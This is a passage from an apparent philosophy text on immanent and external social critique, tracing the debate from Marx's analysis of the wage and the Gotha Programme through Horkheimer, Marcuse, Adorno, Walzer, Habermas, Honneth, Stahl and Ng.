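Marx thinks the capitalist and the worker each have a valid claim under the law of exchange, and concludes that "between equal rights force decides." Ranking laws would not settle their dispute, because both appeal to the same law, unlike Antigone and Creon, who appealed to different ones. In England, Parliament eventually limited the working day, and the Factory Act of 1850 allowed an average of ten hours a day, or sixty a week. Marx attributes this partly to an increasingly threatening workers' movement and partly to the same need that made farmers spread guano on exhausted fields,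 since employers were using up the workforce.

Once the law fixed working hours, an inspector could catch a mill-owner who started the machines fifteen minutes early and cut a few minutes from each meal break. Marx quotes one inspector's calculation that such an owner gained five hours and forty minutes a week, or twenty-seven working days a year. Internal critique is enough to deal with him, because he was breaking a norm. But that norm could not have been derived from the rule of exchange.

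The episode shows how a new standard can fill a gap in an old one, but force explains only which side won. It would have explained a fourteen-hour day just as well if the mill-owners had been stronger. Someone who thinks the ten-hour day was an improvement needs another reason, perhaps the argument about wearing people out.

### Equal right among unequal people

Marx later examined a society in which nobody could live off anyone else's labour, and found fault with its standard too. In 1875 German socialists drafted a joint programme for a congress at Gotha. It promised that the proceeds of labour would belong "undiminished with equal right to all members of society".

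In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, Marx starts by challenging the word "undiminished". A society first has to replace worn-out machinery, expand production and insure itself against accidents. It also has to pay for administration, schools and health services, and support people who can't work. Only the remainder can go to individual workers.

Marx imagines how a society that had just emerged from capitalism might share out what it produces. The means of production belong to everyone. After deductions for common purposes, each worker receives a certificate for the hours he has worked and exchanges it for goods that took the same number of hours to make. Labour exchanges for equal labour, as it was supposed to in the market, and nobody can use the goods to hire other people. Marx grants that principle and practice are "no longer at loggerheads", so an internal critic would have nothing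 left to object to.

Suppose, though, that two workers each hold a certificate for forty hours. One lives alone and the other has three children. Their certificates buy the same amount, but the first household gets forty hours' worth of goods per person and the second gets ten. A third, weaker worker can manage only twenty hours and gets half as much as either of them. Marx calls equal right "a right of inequality". Any right applies one measure to people who differ, and this one treats them only as workers.

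Whether this is a failure by the society's own standard depends on why its members wanted equal right. Those who wanted effort to be rewarded would see nothing wrong, except perhaps in the case of the weaker worker. But others may have wanted people to count equally, and assumed that this meant equal goods for equal labour. Like the doctor who mistook the absence of complaints for health, they find out that they had only a measure of what they wanted, and they have a reason to look for another.

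Marx's replacement is "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" The failure of equal right does not show that this is the only possible replacement, since a child allowance on top of the certificates would also help the parent. But the idea of need does not come entirely from outside, because the first society already sets aside resources for schools, health services and the support of people who can't work before it hands out any certificates, and at least some of this goes to people because they need it. Marx expects the share for common needs to grow. The new principle therefore already operates in part of the old arrangement, which is roughly what he had promised in his letter to Ruge.

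Marx adds conditions for changing the standard that have little to do with argument. Goods can be distributed according to need only after the division of labour has stopped enslaving people, work has become something they want to do, and production has grown enough to supply them. He says that right can never be higher than a society's economic structure. Hegel's knower gets a new standard by discovering what was wrong with her old one, but in Marx's account people may discover what is wrong with equal right and still have to live by it until they produce things differently.

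### Is the wage bargain unjust?

Marx's readers disagree about whether he condemned capitalism as unjust. In 1972 the American philosopher Allen Wood argued in "The Marxian Critique of Justice" that Marx did not. Kain (1986), in *Marx, Justice, and the Dialectic Method*, summarizes Wood's view as being that each epoch produces its own standard of justice, generally meets it, and can be judged only by that standard. By the standard of capitalism, the spinner who is paid three shillings for his labour-power has received what he is due.

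Wood has good evidence. Besides remarking that the seller suffers no injury, Marx asks in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* whether the present distribution, which the bourgeois call fair, isn't "the only 'fair' distribution" on the basis of present-day production. Wood still thought that Marx condemned capitalism, but for other reasons, such as the servitude it imposes and the human capacities it wastes.

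Ziyad Husami replied in 1978 that Marx traced ideas of justice to social classes as well as to whole economic systems. If so, a capitalist society can contain two standards of justice, and workers may judge their wages by their own. Husami also thought a critic could judge capitalism by principles that a later society would put into practice, such as distribution by need. Wood could answer that explaining why workers hold a standard does not show that it applies to the wage bargain. But the same is true of the capitalists' standard, so Wood needs a reason to think that only the standard that fits the economy is valid.

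The political theorist Norman Geras sided with Husami. In *The Controversy About Marx and Justice*, Geras (1989) separates whether Marx condemned capitalism, which hardly anyone disputes, from whether he condemned it as unjust. Geras thinks that the wage is an equal exchange only from the point of view of the market. In the chapter on accumulation, Marx says that the exchange has become "a mere semblance". He calls the surplus a "tribute" and compares the capitalist to a conqueror who buys goods from the conquered with money he has robbed them of, and it is hard to see how someone could rob people without wronging them.

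Geras also counts distribution by need as a principle of justice, although Marx presents it as leaving the "narrow horizon of bourgeois right" behind. This seems correct. The principle applies one measure, need, to everybody and ignores how much they have worked, which makes it a right by Marx's own definition. Geras concludes that Marx did think capitalism was unjust, but did not realize he held this view because he used "justice" too narrowly. McCarney, in *Marx and Justice Again*, praises Geras's survey of the debate but doubts this conclusion, which he regards as a version of a familiar claim that Marx was inconsistent.

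In the same chapter as the conqueror comparison, Marx writes that things look quite different if we consider the whole capitalist class and the whole working class over many years. This view reveals the robbery, but he says it applies "standards entirely foreign to commodity production". The market's own rules apply only to single sales between one buyer and one seller. Marx may well have thought capitalism unjust, but Wood is right that it is not unjust by the law of exchange, and Geras's evidence doesn't bear on this.

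Marx's charge of robbery is immanent critique only if capitalism's own standards include the claim that owners have earned what they own. If the law of exchange is the only standard, the charge is external critique. The broader reading is better, because people who defend actual fortunes seldom argue only that every contract was valid. But the charge then counts against this justification of property, and a defender can escape the charge by giving up the claim that owners have earned what they own.

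Pleasants (2022) reports in *Did Marx really think that capitalism is unjust?* that Wood has persuaded very few Marxists or interpreters of Marx. Some of Wood's opponents go further than Geras. According to *An Ambiguity in Marx's and Engels's Account of Justice and Equality*, Marx is best read as a moral realist, someone who thinks that moral claims can be true whatever a particular society believes. A realist can condemn the "crying contrasts" between rich and poor without asking whose standard he is applying. But he then has to justify his standard independently of the society he criticizes, which Marx told Ruge he wanted to avoid.

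In *Ideology Critique from Hegel and Marx to Critical Theory*, Ng points to another possible source. She takes labour to be Marx's candidate for an experience within existing society that gives people's interest in freedom a basis. Workers deliberately transform the conditions of their lives, and the market depends on their doing so. A standard based on this would be internal to capitalist society without being one of the rules of exchange, and it would fit the reasons Wood thinks Marx really had. It would also explain why wearing someone out is wrong at any price, which the worker's speech leaves out.

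### Who decides what comes next

Stahl objects that even if Marx is right that the rule of property defeats itself, we would know only that we should change the practice, not how. The mill could become common property, or the spinners could own it together and go on selling yarn. Parliament could tax large fortunes so heavily that nobody accumulated much surplus. Or everyone could stop claiming that owners have earned their property. Each change would remove or at least reduce the contradiction. Stahl thinks Marx lost the means of choosing among such changes when he gave up Hegel's idea that practices have a conceptual content, where Hegel could look for the next standard.

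Marx expected the working class to choose among the possible changes. Capitalism produces a class of people who own nothing but their labour-power, and large-scale industry brings them together. In the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, Marx quotes the claim in the *Communist Manifesto*, which he wrote with Friedrich Engels, that this class alone is "really revolutionary". Because it grew up with large-scale industry, it does not want to go back to the workshop. It wants to keep the factories and strip production of its capitalist character. Only some of the possible changes would satisfy these interests, so the others would be ruled out.

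Actual workers often wanted something else, such as a shorter day and better pay. Marx and Engels answered in *The Holy Family* (1845) that what matters is what the proletariat is and what it will therefore be compelled to do, whatever any individual proletarian, or even the whole proletariat, currently regards as its aim.

Stahl replies that the unified agent Marx had in mind has never existed, and that the answer would not apply to other practices anyway. A critic of the family or of academic hiring can't assume that the practice is producing a class of people who will know how to change it. Even if the prediction is correct, it does not show that people ought to do what they will be compelled to do. It would give a mill-owner a reason to sell his mill in time, but no reason to think he had been wrong to own it.

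Marx did not rely on the prediction himself. In 1875 a socialist party was the nearest thing Germany had to an organized proletariat, and its draft programme asked for equal right to the proceeds of labour. Instead of inferring that equal right must be the next standard, Marx wrote to the party's leaders to object that some workers have more children than others, so an equal share would have to support more people in some families.

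## When a society cannot meet its own ideals

Marx expected the working class to choose the next standard, but by the 1930s this was hard to believe. The National Socialists had banned Germany's workers' parties and trade unions, and the workers had not stopped them. Max Horkheimer, who directed the Institute for Social Research in exile in New York, wrote in *Traditional and Critical Theory* (1937) that even the situation of the proletariat was "no guarantee of correct knowledge". He thought intellectuals who simply adopted the workers' current opinions were submitting to the society that had formed those opinions.

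Horkheimer also kept the part of Marx's method that holds a society to the ideals it proclaims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, his writings of the 1930s largely set the method of the Frankfurt School and influenced his colleagues Herbert Marcuse and Adorno. All three had to ask what happens to this method when people respond to an unmet ideal by weakening or abandoning it.

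### Taking the bourgeoisie at its word

The European middle classes defended their social order by appealing to free exchange, free competition and a harmony of interests. Horkheimer proposes to take these ideas seriously and follow them to their conclusion, where he expects them to conflict with the society they were meant to justify. In a passage quoted in *Immanente Kritik heute* (Romero, 2014), Horkheimer and Adorno later described the same attitude with some irony, writing that the philosopher believes the division of labour exists for people's benefit and that progress leads to freedom, and so soon comes into conflict with both.

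In a postscript to his essay, Horkheimer lists several ideas that have turned into their opposites. Fair exchange has turned into deeper injustice, which summarizes Marx's argument about the wage, and a free economy has turned into control by monopolies. Free competition can lead to monopoly because some firms fail and the successful ones buy them up. This can continue until only a few firms are left and there is little competition, even if the winners follow every rule.

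A liberal can answer that the state should break up monopolies, as American law has allowed since 1890. But Horkheimer thinks the managers of very large firms gain influence first over minor courts and officials and eventually over the whole state, which would leave nobody to enforce such a law. This political claim fits some countries much better than others. Where it is wrong, the critique is only internal, because competition needs the state to enforce its rules but the ideal can stay as it is.

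In "Traditional and Critical Theory," Horkheimer distrusts even words like "useful" and "productive" as his society understands them, so he needs a standard besides the ideals it proclaims. He looks for one in work. He thinks that people who work together are already aiming, without quite realizing it, at a society organized to meet everyone's needs. But later in the essay he says that there are no general criteria for judging critical theory, and that it has nothing on its side except a concern to abolish injustice. A factory owner who lacked this concern could accept everything Horkheimer says about monopolies and see no reason to oppose them.

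### How an ideal can shrink

Marcuse wanted to know why people put up with the gap. In *Affirmative Character of Culture*, also from 1937, he contrasts constant sermons about personal freedom and dignity with the degradation most people lived in. He argues that people tolerated this because their idea of freedom had changed. In the Renaissance, a great personality was someone who had won power and fame by his own efforts. After Kant, personality became a matter of the soul. People could now count as inwardly free while accepting their circumstances as the place where they had to do their duty. A clerk with no say over his working day can be free in this sense, and may even feel free while listening to a concert.

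Hegel's doctor improved her idea of health after it failed, but Marcuse describes people who changed their idea of freedom for the worse by expecting less from it. The less demanding ideal matches their lives better than the old one did, so they have made progress if all that matters is whether concept and object correspond. Anyone who hopes that standards will improve when practices fail to meet them needs a way to tell these two kinds of change apart.

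Marcuse asks what has become possible. He thinks people could by now satisfy wants they had previously satisfied only in art, so there was no longer any excuse for confining those wants to art. In a companion essay, "Philosophy and Critical Theory", he says that critical theory takes its goals only from tendencies already present in society. But one of the strongest tendencies in 1937 was towards the authoritarian state, which Marcuse rejected. He chose among tendencies by asking which of them served the freedom and happiness of individuals, and he did not get that question from the tendencies themselves. He comes close to admitting this when he writes that reason and happiness are "concerns of mankind" as well as categories of bourgeois philosophy.

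### Two critics of a bad novel

Adorno compared two ways of criticizing a culture in his essay "Cultural Criticism and Society" (in *Prisms*, 1955). Transcendent critique, his name for a kind of external critique, rejects the culture as a whole, while immanent critique starts from the culture's own norms.

A transcendent critic judges a society from outside it. Faced with a novel in which a poor clerk works hard and ends up marrying the factory owner's daughter, she calls it petty-bourgeois ideology. Adorno thinks her outside standpoint is as fictitious as an invented utopia. In practice, such critics fall back on some idea of a natural, healthy life, which is one of the most common ideas in the society they reject. He also objects that she can apply the label without understanding the book. He adds that in the Soviet Union, the wholesale dismissal of ideology had already become a pretext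 for terror.

The immanent critic notices that the author had to kill off a rich uncle halfway through the novel, because nothing in the clerk's job could have brought him anywhere near the daughter. The plot becomes implausible exactly where hard work was supposed to be rewarded. Adorno warns against blaming such a flaw too quickly on the author's lack of skill, since perhaps nobody could have written this story without such a contrivance. A better novel would leave the contradiction in plain view. On his account, the book's falsehood lies in suggesting that society already rewards work, not in the ideal that it should.

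Adorno also criticizes the immanent critic. She may become a connoisseur who can explain the uncle in detail but not why clerks are poor, and her understanding doesn't raise anybody's pay. Close reading alone won't lead her to the truth either, because she has to know something about clerks' wages that isn't in the novel before she can see the uncle as more than clumsy plotting. Adorno concludes that a critic must both take part in a culture and keep her distance from it.

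The critic brings knowledge of wages to the novel but still judges it by its own standard, that hard work should pay, so the critique remains immanent.

### What we mean by "free"

In *Negative Dialectics* (1966), Adorno explains how an ideal and its instances can fail to match even when nobody is cheating. The judgement that Marx's spinner is free is true in one sense, since nobody owns him and he may refuse any job. But by "free" we also mean that people direct their own lives, and the spinner is a long way from that.

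Adorno thinks the concept of freedom is at fault as well as the spinner's circumstances, whereas an internal critic would blame only the circumstances. To call people "free" as they now live, we have to reduce the word to what they actually have, such as the right to sign a contract, and it loses the meaning we wanted. If we keep that meaning, the word applies to no one. The spinner also has needs and attachments that have little to do with freedom, so even a society that matched the concept perfectly might not do him justice.

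Hegel expected a society's failure to meet its own ideals to produce a better concept of them. Adorno denied that we reach something good just by negating something bad. When we see that freedom of contract is not freedom, we learn one thing that freedom isn't, but we still don't know what it is. Adorno thought, as de Boer does, that Hegel had settled the outcome in advance.

A vague idea of freedom may be enough to recognize that freedom of contract falls short, even if it is far too vague to design a society with. A Hegelian might reply that we couldn't recognize the shortfall unless we already knew what fuller freedom would be. But people can often hear that a note is out of tune without being able to sing the right one.

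Gordon Finlayson argued in 2014 against the usual account, in which Adorno and his colleagues refined a method inherited from Hegel through Marx. He accepts that Adorno still endorsed immanent critique in the late 1960s, but denies that Adorno's dialectic is fundamentally Hegelian. Hegel's dialectic advances in stages towards a system that finally returns to its own beginning, whereas Adorno did not expect dialectic to advance towards such a system or return to where it began.

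*Contribution to the Theory of Ideology* (1954) offers some evidence on the other side, since Adorno describes the critique of ideology there as determinate negation in Hegel's sense. But he explains this as confronting an idea with its realization, and he doesn't mention a new idea resulting from it. He seems to have kept Hegel's point that we learn something specific from each failure and dropped the claim that the failure also gives us the next standard. If so, Finlayson is right on that last point, which matters most for revising standards.

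### The lie that nobody has to believe

In the same essay, Adorno sets a limit to immanent critique. He says that ideology is justification, which people need only when they already find a state of affairs questionable, and which requires some idea of justice. Where rulers rely on naked force, there is no ideology to criticize. Adorno also thinks that the writers who argued for absolute monarchy after the French Revolution undermined it, because by arguing they treated their readers as equals entitled to reasons. Where people still took monarchy for granted, a rational theory of it would have sounded like an insult to the king.

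An immanent critic therefore needs opponents who make claims. If liberals say that markets make people free, she can check whether people are free. Adorno thought it naive to try the same with National Socialism, because even the people who devised its doctrines didn't expect anyone to take them seriously. They used absurd claims to test what people would accept under an implied threat. Horkheimer had similarly written in 1937 that a speaker's power over his listeners only increases when they realize he doesn't believe what he is saying. Adorno recommended asking instead who benefits from such doctrines and why modern society produces people who respond to them.

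He exaggerates, since some National Socialists believed what they said, and the regime did proclaim an ideal, the "national community". A critic could have shown that the regime fell short of it. But the ideal was defined partly by whom it excluded, so a regime that fully lived up to it would have been worse. Immanent critique can therefore fail even when rulers sincerely profess an ideal, if nobody should want them to meet it.

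Adorno then says much the same about the Western democracies of the 1950s. He thinks their films, magazines and television no longer present society as just, only as the way things are and must be. In *Prisms* he had already written of a lie "which does not seek belief but commands silence", and had conceded that immanent critique is dragged down with the object it criticises.

This is much less convincing. In 1954, the year of Adorno's essay on ideology, the United States Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The families who brought the case had held the country to a promise of equal protection that had been in its constitution since 1868. Adorno's limit is real, but a critic must determine case by case whether a particular government has stopped justifying itself.

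In *A whole lot of misery*, Freyenhagen allows that Adorno may have been wrong about the facts. He also agrees with the philosopher Robin Celikates that people may be unable to simply give up some values, because their self-understanding depends on them. A critic could then appeal to these values whether or not anyone professes them. Habermas later looked for such values in the way people communicate.

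### Condemning without an ideal

Adorno went on condemning modern society even though he thought it had few ideals left to betray. Freyenhagen explains this by reading him as a negative Aristotelian. Aristotelians judge a living thing by what is good for its kind, so a cat with three legs is defective even if most cats in its generation were born that way. In ethics, they usually start from an account of the good human life. On Freyenhagen's reading, Adorno thought that nobody could give such an account yet, because no society had allowed people to live that life. But we have learned a great deal about what is bad for human beings from a long history of domination and suffering, and this is enough to give us reasons, just as someone can have a good reason to pull her hand out of a fire without a theory of the good life.

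Adorno's best-known demand is definite, and it doesn't depend on any picture of a good society. He wrote that Hitler had forced a new imperative on people, to arrange their thoughts and actions so that Auschwitz would not repeat itself. A society could satisfy this demand and still be a poor place to live. Freyenhagen says that even if we avoided everything we know to be bad, we would have secured only the minimum that people need to live well, whatever living well turns out to be.

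Brian O'Connor, another Adorno scholar, objects that we can't understand what is bad without some knowledge of what is good. People choose painful things and find them fulfilling, and the wrong of torture goes beyond the pain. Freyenhagen replies that Adorno recognized many kinds of badness besides physical pain, and that we learn what justice requires partly by starting from cases such as torture and slavery. He concedes that without knowing the good we may be unable to explain fully what is wrong with torture. This does little to weaken his position, because nobody needs a full explanation before trying to stop torture.

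Lacking a view of the good life would be a bigger problem for Freyenhagen's Adorno where one harm has to be weighed against another. A safety rule might close a dangerous mine and leave a town without work, and it is hard to see how to rank these harms without some view, however rough, of what a life should contain. Freyenhagen's Adorno has no principle for such cases and relies on the judgement of critical individuals. Celikates worries that this leaves criticism to the lucky and the privileged. Freyenhagen answers that everyone could learn to judge well in a better society, but this doesn't help with cases like the mine in the present one.

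It is also doubtful whether this is still immanent critique. Freyenhagen denies that it is external, because the misery occurs inside the society and the critic needs no access to anything beyond it. The critic's evidence does come from inside the society, but her standard depends on what human beings are like, and would apply even to a society that had never professed or practised anything better. Her standard therefore makes her an external critic, though one who has studied the society from within. This approach lets Adorno condemn a regime that offers no justification for itself, but he can no longer claim to have taken the standard from the regime.

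### Giving up a standard without a replacement

Freyenhagen quotes Adorno's remark in *Negative Dialectics* that in the right condition everything would be only slightly different from now, but we can't imagine how even the smallest thing would then be. If Adorno is right, people can know that one of their standards has failed and have no idea what should replace it.

People can still act despite this ignorance. In 1833 the British Parliament barred children under nine from working in most textile mills. Its members could see what the mills were doing to the children without agreeing on what childhood is for, and waiting for a complete theory would have kept the children at work. But someone then had to decide whether the children belonged in a schoolroom or in the fields, and the harm done in the mills did not settle that question.

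## Where unstated standards are supposed to be found

Adorno thought that modern societies had mostly stopped professing ideals that a critic could hold them to. But a society may have standards that nobody professes, such as an office's rule about staying late. Critics after Adorno disagree about where to look for these unstated standards.

### The larger meaning of a shared word

The American political theorist Michael Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, looks for unstated standards in the morality that people already share. He thinks a critic doesn't need to discover moral truths or invent principles. He imagines travellers from different cultures who meet in outer space, forget their own values and languages, and agree on rules for living together. The rules may work well there, but he sees no reason for the travellers to take them home, which he compares to treating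 a hotel room as the model of a human home. When people ask what the right thing to do is, he argues, they usually want to know what is right for *us* to do, and they answer by interpreting their own laws, stories, rituals and principles.

Shared ideas have implications that no one has yet noticed because rulers have to justify themselves to the people they rule. When the French middle classes demanded equality in 1789, they meant equality before the law and careers open to talent. The novelist Anatole France joked that this gave everyone an equal right to sleep under the bridges of Paris. But poorer people would not have supported the demand if equality had meant only legal equality and open careers. It also suggested that no citizen is better than another, and a later critic can make this secondary meaning the main one. Walzer takes this idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. The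 unstated standard is an implication that people have not yet drawn from a shared idea.

Walzer knows that interpretation seems to favor keeping things as they are, and he answers with the example of John Locke. Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) relied on the old Protestant belief that only sincere faith saves anyone. Force can make people profess a faith but not sincerely believe it, so persecutors can't save the souls they say they are saving. Locke reached this conclusion, which was revolutionary at the time, without needing any new theology.

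Stahl still thinks that Walzer favours whichever interpretation is dominant. Few modern practices rest on a single set of beliefs that everybody accepts, and the official version, as Marx warned, is usually that of the powerful. Walzer answers that the official version can be made to fit the facts only with difficulty, and that most people are partly aware of this. He compares a good interpretation to a good reading of a poem, which is not the average of what all its readers think.

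This leaves open what makes one reading better than another. Walzer calls the readers "the effective authority", and Stahl objects that a community could then never be wrong to reject a critic. The objection is a little unfair, since Walzer adds that readers change their minds and that the critic may always reopen the argument. But he can't say what makes the critic right before readers come to agree with her. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor proposes tests for a better interpretation, for example whether it expresses a community's norms more fully or holds up better against objections. Stahl asks why a community should accept these tests rather than prefer, say, the interpretation closest to what its ancestors intended.

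Procyshyn, in a review of Stahl's book *Immanent Critique*, finds it uncharitable to class Walzer and Taylor as immanent critics and then fault them for failing at it, since they call their own work internal or constructive criticism. Locke's argument is internal critique because it leaves the Protestant idea of salvation unchanged. The argument about equality goes further by changing what people mean by "equality".

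### Does a critic need a theory of society?

Stahl's alternative is to look for norms in how people deal with one another, whatever they believe about it. A critic who does this needs some theory of how a society works, and Walzer, in *Social Criticism and Social Theory*, doubts that she gains much from it. Isaiah condemned the rich for grinding the faces of the poor without any theory of value. Horkheimer used an elaborate theory of mass society to complain that pedestrians now waited for traffic lights, when in 1900 they had crossed the street as they pleased. Walzer points out that the waiting pedestrians may be talking politics.

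Honneth replied that Isaiah attacked particular instances of bad behaviour, whereas Marx explained how a whole society produces exploitation without anybody intending it. Both can be right, because they have different tasks in mind. A critic can recognize cruelty without a theory, but has to know how a practice works to show that it is in practical contradiction.

### What speakers take for granted

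Habermas wrote in 1976 that bourgeois ideals had "gone into retirement", so critics could no longer expect agreement when they appealed to them. He went on to look for norms in talking to each other, which people cannot give up. Stahl's *Habermas and the Project of Immanent Critique* reconstructs the argument. If I tell you that the bridge is closed, I imply that this is true, that I am in a position to tell you and that I mean it, and you may challenge me on any of these. A liar relies on the same understanding, since a lie works only if you take it for an honest statement. Habermas concludes that talk aimed at reaching agreement is the original use of language, and that manipulation depends on it.

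People who try to reach agreement by argument commit themselves to certain rules, even if they have never thought about them. They must not shut out speakers or arguments arbitrarily, and they have to put their demands in terms that take account of everyone's interests. Suppose a head teacher calls a meeting about new school hours, refuses to let the parents who work nights speak, and then announces what "the parents have agreed". She could have imposed the hours on her own authority, but by calling the result an agreement she appealed to the rule against shutting out speakers, which she had just broken.

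On Stahl's reading, Habermas ties the rules of argument to history. If they followed from the nature of language alone, they would hold in any society, and using them would be closer to external critique. In traditional societies, custom and religious authority settled most questions before anyone could argue about them. Modern people have to keep renewing their shared knowledge, norms and identities through discussion. Habermas calls this shared background the lifeworld, and the rules of argument acquire their full force only where discussion sustains it.

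Critics often object that the rules are too formal. The rules require the head teacher to listen to the night workers, but they don't determine when school should start, let alone whether schools should select by ability. Walzer argues that if Habermas specifies the conditions of a fair discussion in detail, so few conclusions remain possible that a philosopher could reach them alone, but if he specifies them loosely, people can agree on almost anything, including something dreadful.

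Habermas's defenders can accept much of this. Procyshyn regards it as an advantage that people in different societies can decide for themselves what counts as a good reason. The parents know more about bedtimes and bus routes than a philosopher does, so a theory would not fail by leaving the school hours to them. Yet it would give a critic little to say about a school whose parents had all spoken freely and chosen cruel punishments for their children.

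Habermas's more substantial criticism of modern societies is that markets and administrations, which coordinate people through money and power, do harm when they take over areas of life that depend on people talking things through. He calls this takeover colonization. But it is unclear whether this criticism draws on the rules of argument. As Stahl reports, the philosopher Timo Jütten suspects that it rests on the external standard that social dysfunction is undesirable.

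### Recognition at work

Honneth thinks that Habermas starts too late, because people have to see one another as worth arguing with before they can argue. Whiteley (2024), in *Honneth's Project of Normative Reconstruction*, explains that for Honneth all social integration depends on mutual recognition. People get self-confidence from the love of those close to them, self-respect from having their rights respected, and self-esteem from the solidarity of others who value what they do. Institutions that depend on people's cooperation lead them to expect recognition, and feelings of humiliation or disrespect are a sign that an institution has not met that expectation.

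Suppose that the women who look after the residents of a care home earn less than the men who service its lifts. The manager says that pay depends on what each person contributes, and the staff accept the differences on that understanding. When he adds that caring comes naturally to women, the carers feel insulted as well as underpaid. A critic who follows Honneth would treat their feeling of insult as evidence that they had been entitled to expect the home to count caring as work.

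Habermas's later theory makes this case harder to describe, because it holds that parts of society such as the economy are coordinated by money and no longer by shared norms. Honneth, following the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, holds that every part of society rests on shared values, so he can criticize a wage by the labour market's own norms.

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser objects that recognition can't be the critic's only concern, because low status and economic disadvantage are different problems. Honneth answers that people fight over money partly because they disagree about whose work counts, and that without expectations about whose work should count they would only be bargaining. His answer seems right about the lifts but is less convincing if the home closes because its owner has lost a fortune on shipping, since the carers could have everyone's esteem and still lose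 their jobs.

Feelings of disrespect are also unreliable evidence. If the carers' pay catches up, the lift engineers may feel humiliated too. Whiteley argues that Honneth must have something narrower in mind than wounded pride, which he compares to the rage of a two-year-old who has not yet learned to share power. Only violations of expectations that people could reasonably have of each other should count. The engineers' complaint then probably fails. But the critic reaches that verdict by asking what is reasonable, and uses the feelings only to decide where to look.

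A critic who takes all her norms from existing institutions may also find it hard to reject an institution altogether. In *Honneth on Social Pathologies*, Freyenhagen criticizes Honneth for becoming increasingly reformist.

### The genealogical proviso

Honneth (2001), in *Reconstructive Social Critique with a Genealogical Reservation*, allows critics to use only ideals that "have already taken some form in the present social order". But a norm that is part of an institution may keep its wording while its meaning shifts in use, which can mislead critics who rely on it. Honneth therefore requires critics to check the norm against its history. He calls this check genealogical, a term that goes back to Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault, who traced how familiar ideas came to have their present functions.

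A firm's employees might ask for flexible hours so that they can collect their children from school, and the firm might agree and add flexibility to its list of values. Over the years, managers might come to use the word to mean a willingness to answer messages at ten at night. A critic who then demanded that the firm live up to its ideal of flexibility would be asking employees to answer more late messages. If she knew the history, she could instead hold the firm to what the employees originally wanted.

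Whiteley connects the proviso with Foucault's histories of madness, crime and sexuality. Old ways of treating the mad look bizarre to us, but they made sense to people at the time, and we have no guarantee that our own practices are any different. People may have no accepted way of saying what is wrong with an arrangement, because its norms determine which complaints sound sensible. For example, an employee who refused to answer at night would count as inflexible under the firm's norms.

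The critic can learn from history that a norm has changed, but not whether it changed for the worse. The signers of the American Declaration of Independence declared in 1776 that all men are created equal, but did not apply this to the people they enslaved. The later meaning of the phrase is plainly better than the original one. The critic needs something besides history to distinguish this case from the firm's, and for Honneth this is again mutual recognition.

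### The standing to correct

According to Stahl, Habermas and Honneth each describe a special kind of practice in which unstated norms seem plausible, but neither explains in general what it is for a practice to have a norm that its members don't know about. Stahl treats this as a version of Ludwig Wittgenstein's puzzle about following rules.

Immanent critics need norms that exist in a practice without being regularities in what people do or beliefs about what they should do. The rules for using words are an example. We call cakes and kind people sweet, but calling a building sweet because it is tall would be a mistake, and it is surprisingly hard to say why. Our past uses of the word don't settle it, because they fit endlessly many rules, including some that allow tall buildings from tomorrow onwards. A definition in the speaker's head doesn't settle it either, since the words in the definition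 need rules of their own. And if a use were correct whenever it felt right to the speaker, she could never make a mistake. People clearly do misuse words, so norms of this kind must be able to exist.

Stahl adapts his solution from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. A community has a norm if each member grants every other member the standing to criticize her when she breaks it. Members don't have to be able to state the norm, but they do have to react to each other's criticisms as well as conduct, accepting some criticisms and dismissing others.

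In the office example, the cold looks and apologies fitted three rules equally well: "stay late", "never leave before the manager" and "never leave while a colleague is still busy". On Monday, Anna leaves at six while Tom is finishing a report. He gives her a cold look, she apologizes, and nobody finds this odd. On Tuesday, everyone except the manager has finished by six. Anna leaves, Tom gives her the same look, and the others tell him to leave her alone. If their reactions continue like this, they have the third rule, although they would all deny having any.

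Then Priya starts working from home. At six Anna sees no one busy and leaves, while Priya still has half the team's invoices to do. Anna thinks she has done nothing wrong, and nobody else in the office has considered the question. The next morning Priya complains. Anna can argue about what the rule requires, but she can't tell Priya to mind her own business, because she has always accepted such complaints from people left alone with the work. If the others think it over and side with Priya, then on Stahl's account they can say that Anna broke the rule the night before, even though none of them thought so then. A rule can therefore bind people to more than any of them currently thinks it requires.

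A sceptic will say that they made up a new rule on the spot. The reactions before that morning were finite too, and they fitted a rule that covers only colleagues in the room. Stahl answers that a practice includes commitments about who may settle such disagreements and make an interpretation binding on the rest. Procyshyn finds this solution cogent, and thinks Stahl has shown conclusively that nobody who looks for norms in practices can avoid the puzzle. Stahl is clearly right about that. We can use his solution to say who may decide Priya's case, but we can't conclude from it that the answer already existed on the evening Anna went home. If it didn't, a critic who announces what the rule requires is partly making a proposal, much as de Boer thought critics should admit.

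One advantage of Stahl's theory over Walzer's is that it allows a practice to have several norms, which may conflict with each other and with what people profess. Sociologists have found that workers sometimes repeat others' low opinion of working-class culture, while in practice they expect solidarity from one another and resent anyone who withholds it. A critic can use this expectation of solidarity to challenge the low opinion.

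But the hidden norm may be worse than the professed one. Stahl imagines a community that sincerely professes equality between women and men, while its members treat women badly and approve of others who do so. By his definition, discrimination is a norm of that community. He does not want a critic to recommend that people start professing it. He holds that commitment to a norm gives people some reason to follow it, but that here the reason is very weak and moral reasons outweigh it. These moral reasons can't come from the hidden norm. A critic might take them from what this community professes, but in other cases she may have to look outside the practice.

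According to Procyshyn, Stahl also wants critics to examine how a society establishes and maintains its norms, since people may hold the right values in an unacceptable form. In the office, it is decent to want not to leave a colleague alone with the work. But as long as everyone denies that there is a rule, nobody can suggest that it should stop applying at seven.

### Living beings who know that they are alive

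Ng worries that a critic who starts from the complaints she finds in a society will choose among them arbitrarily. The movements the critic has heard of have already won some attention, so she may overlook people whose suffering nobody has put into words. Companies can also adopt a movement's slogans to sell things. Ng therefore wants to base critique on the relation between life and self-consciousness, which she thinks is present in everything human beings do.

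Ng finds it in Hegel's logic and in Marx's early writings. Marx says that an animal is immediately one with its life-activity, whereas human beings make theirs an object of will. A cow eats when it is hungry, but a person, who also has to eat, can cook for friends, keep a fast or go on hunger strike. For Ng, freedom consists in shaping a life that one also has to live, and a society goes wrong when it distorts this relation. She names three conditions of every human life: having a body, depending on nature and depending on other people. People can suffer under each of these conditions and also find freedom in it.

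Ng's example is the oppression of women. Societies have often restricted women to sustaining life, by bearing children and looking after households, and given them little say over what their own lives should be. If women in such a society become submissive, the belief that women are submissive fits the facts. Ng still calls the belief false, because the reality it fits is wrong and blocks women's freedom.

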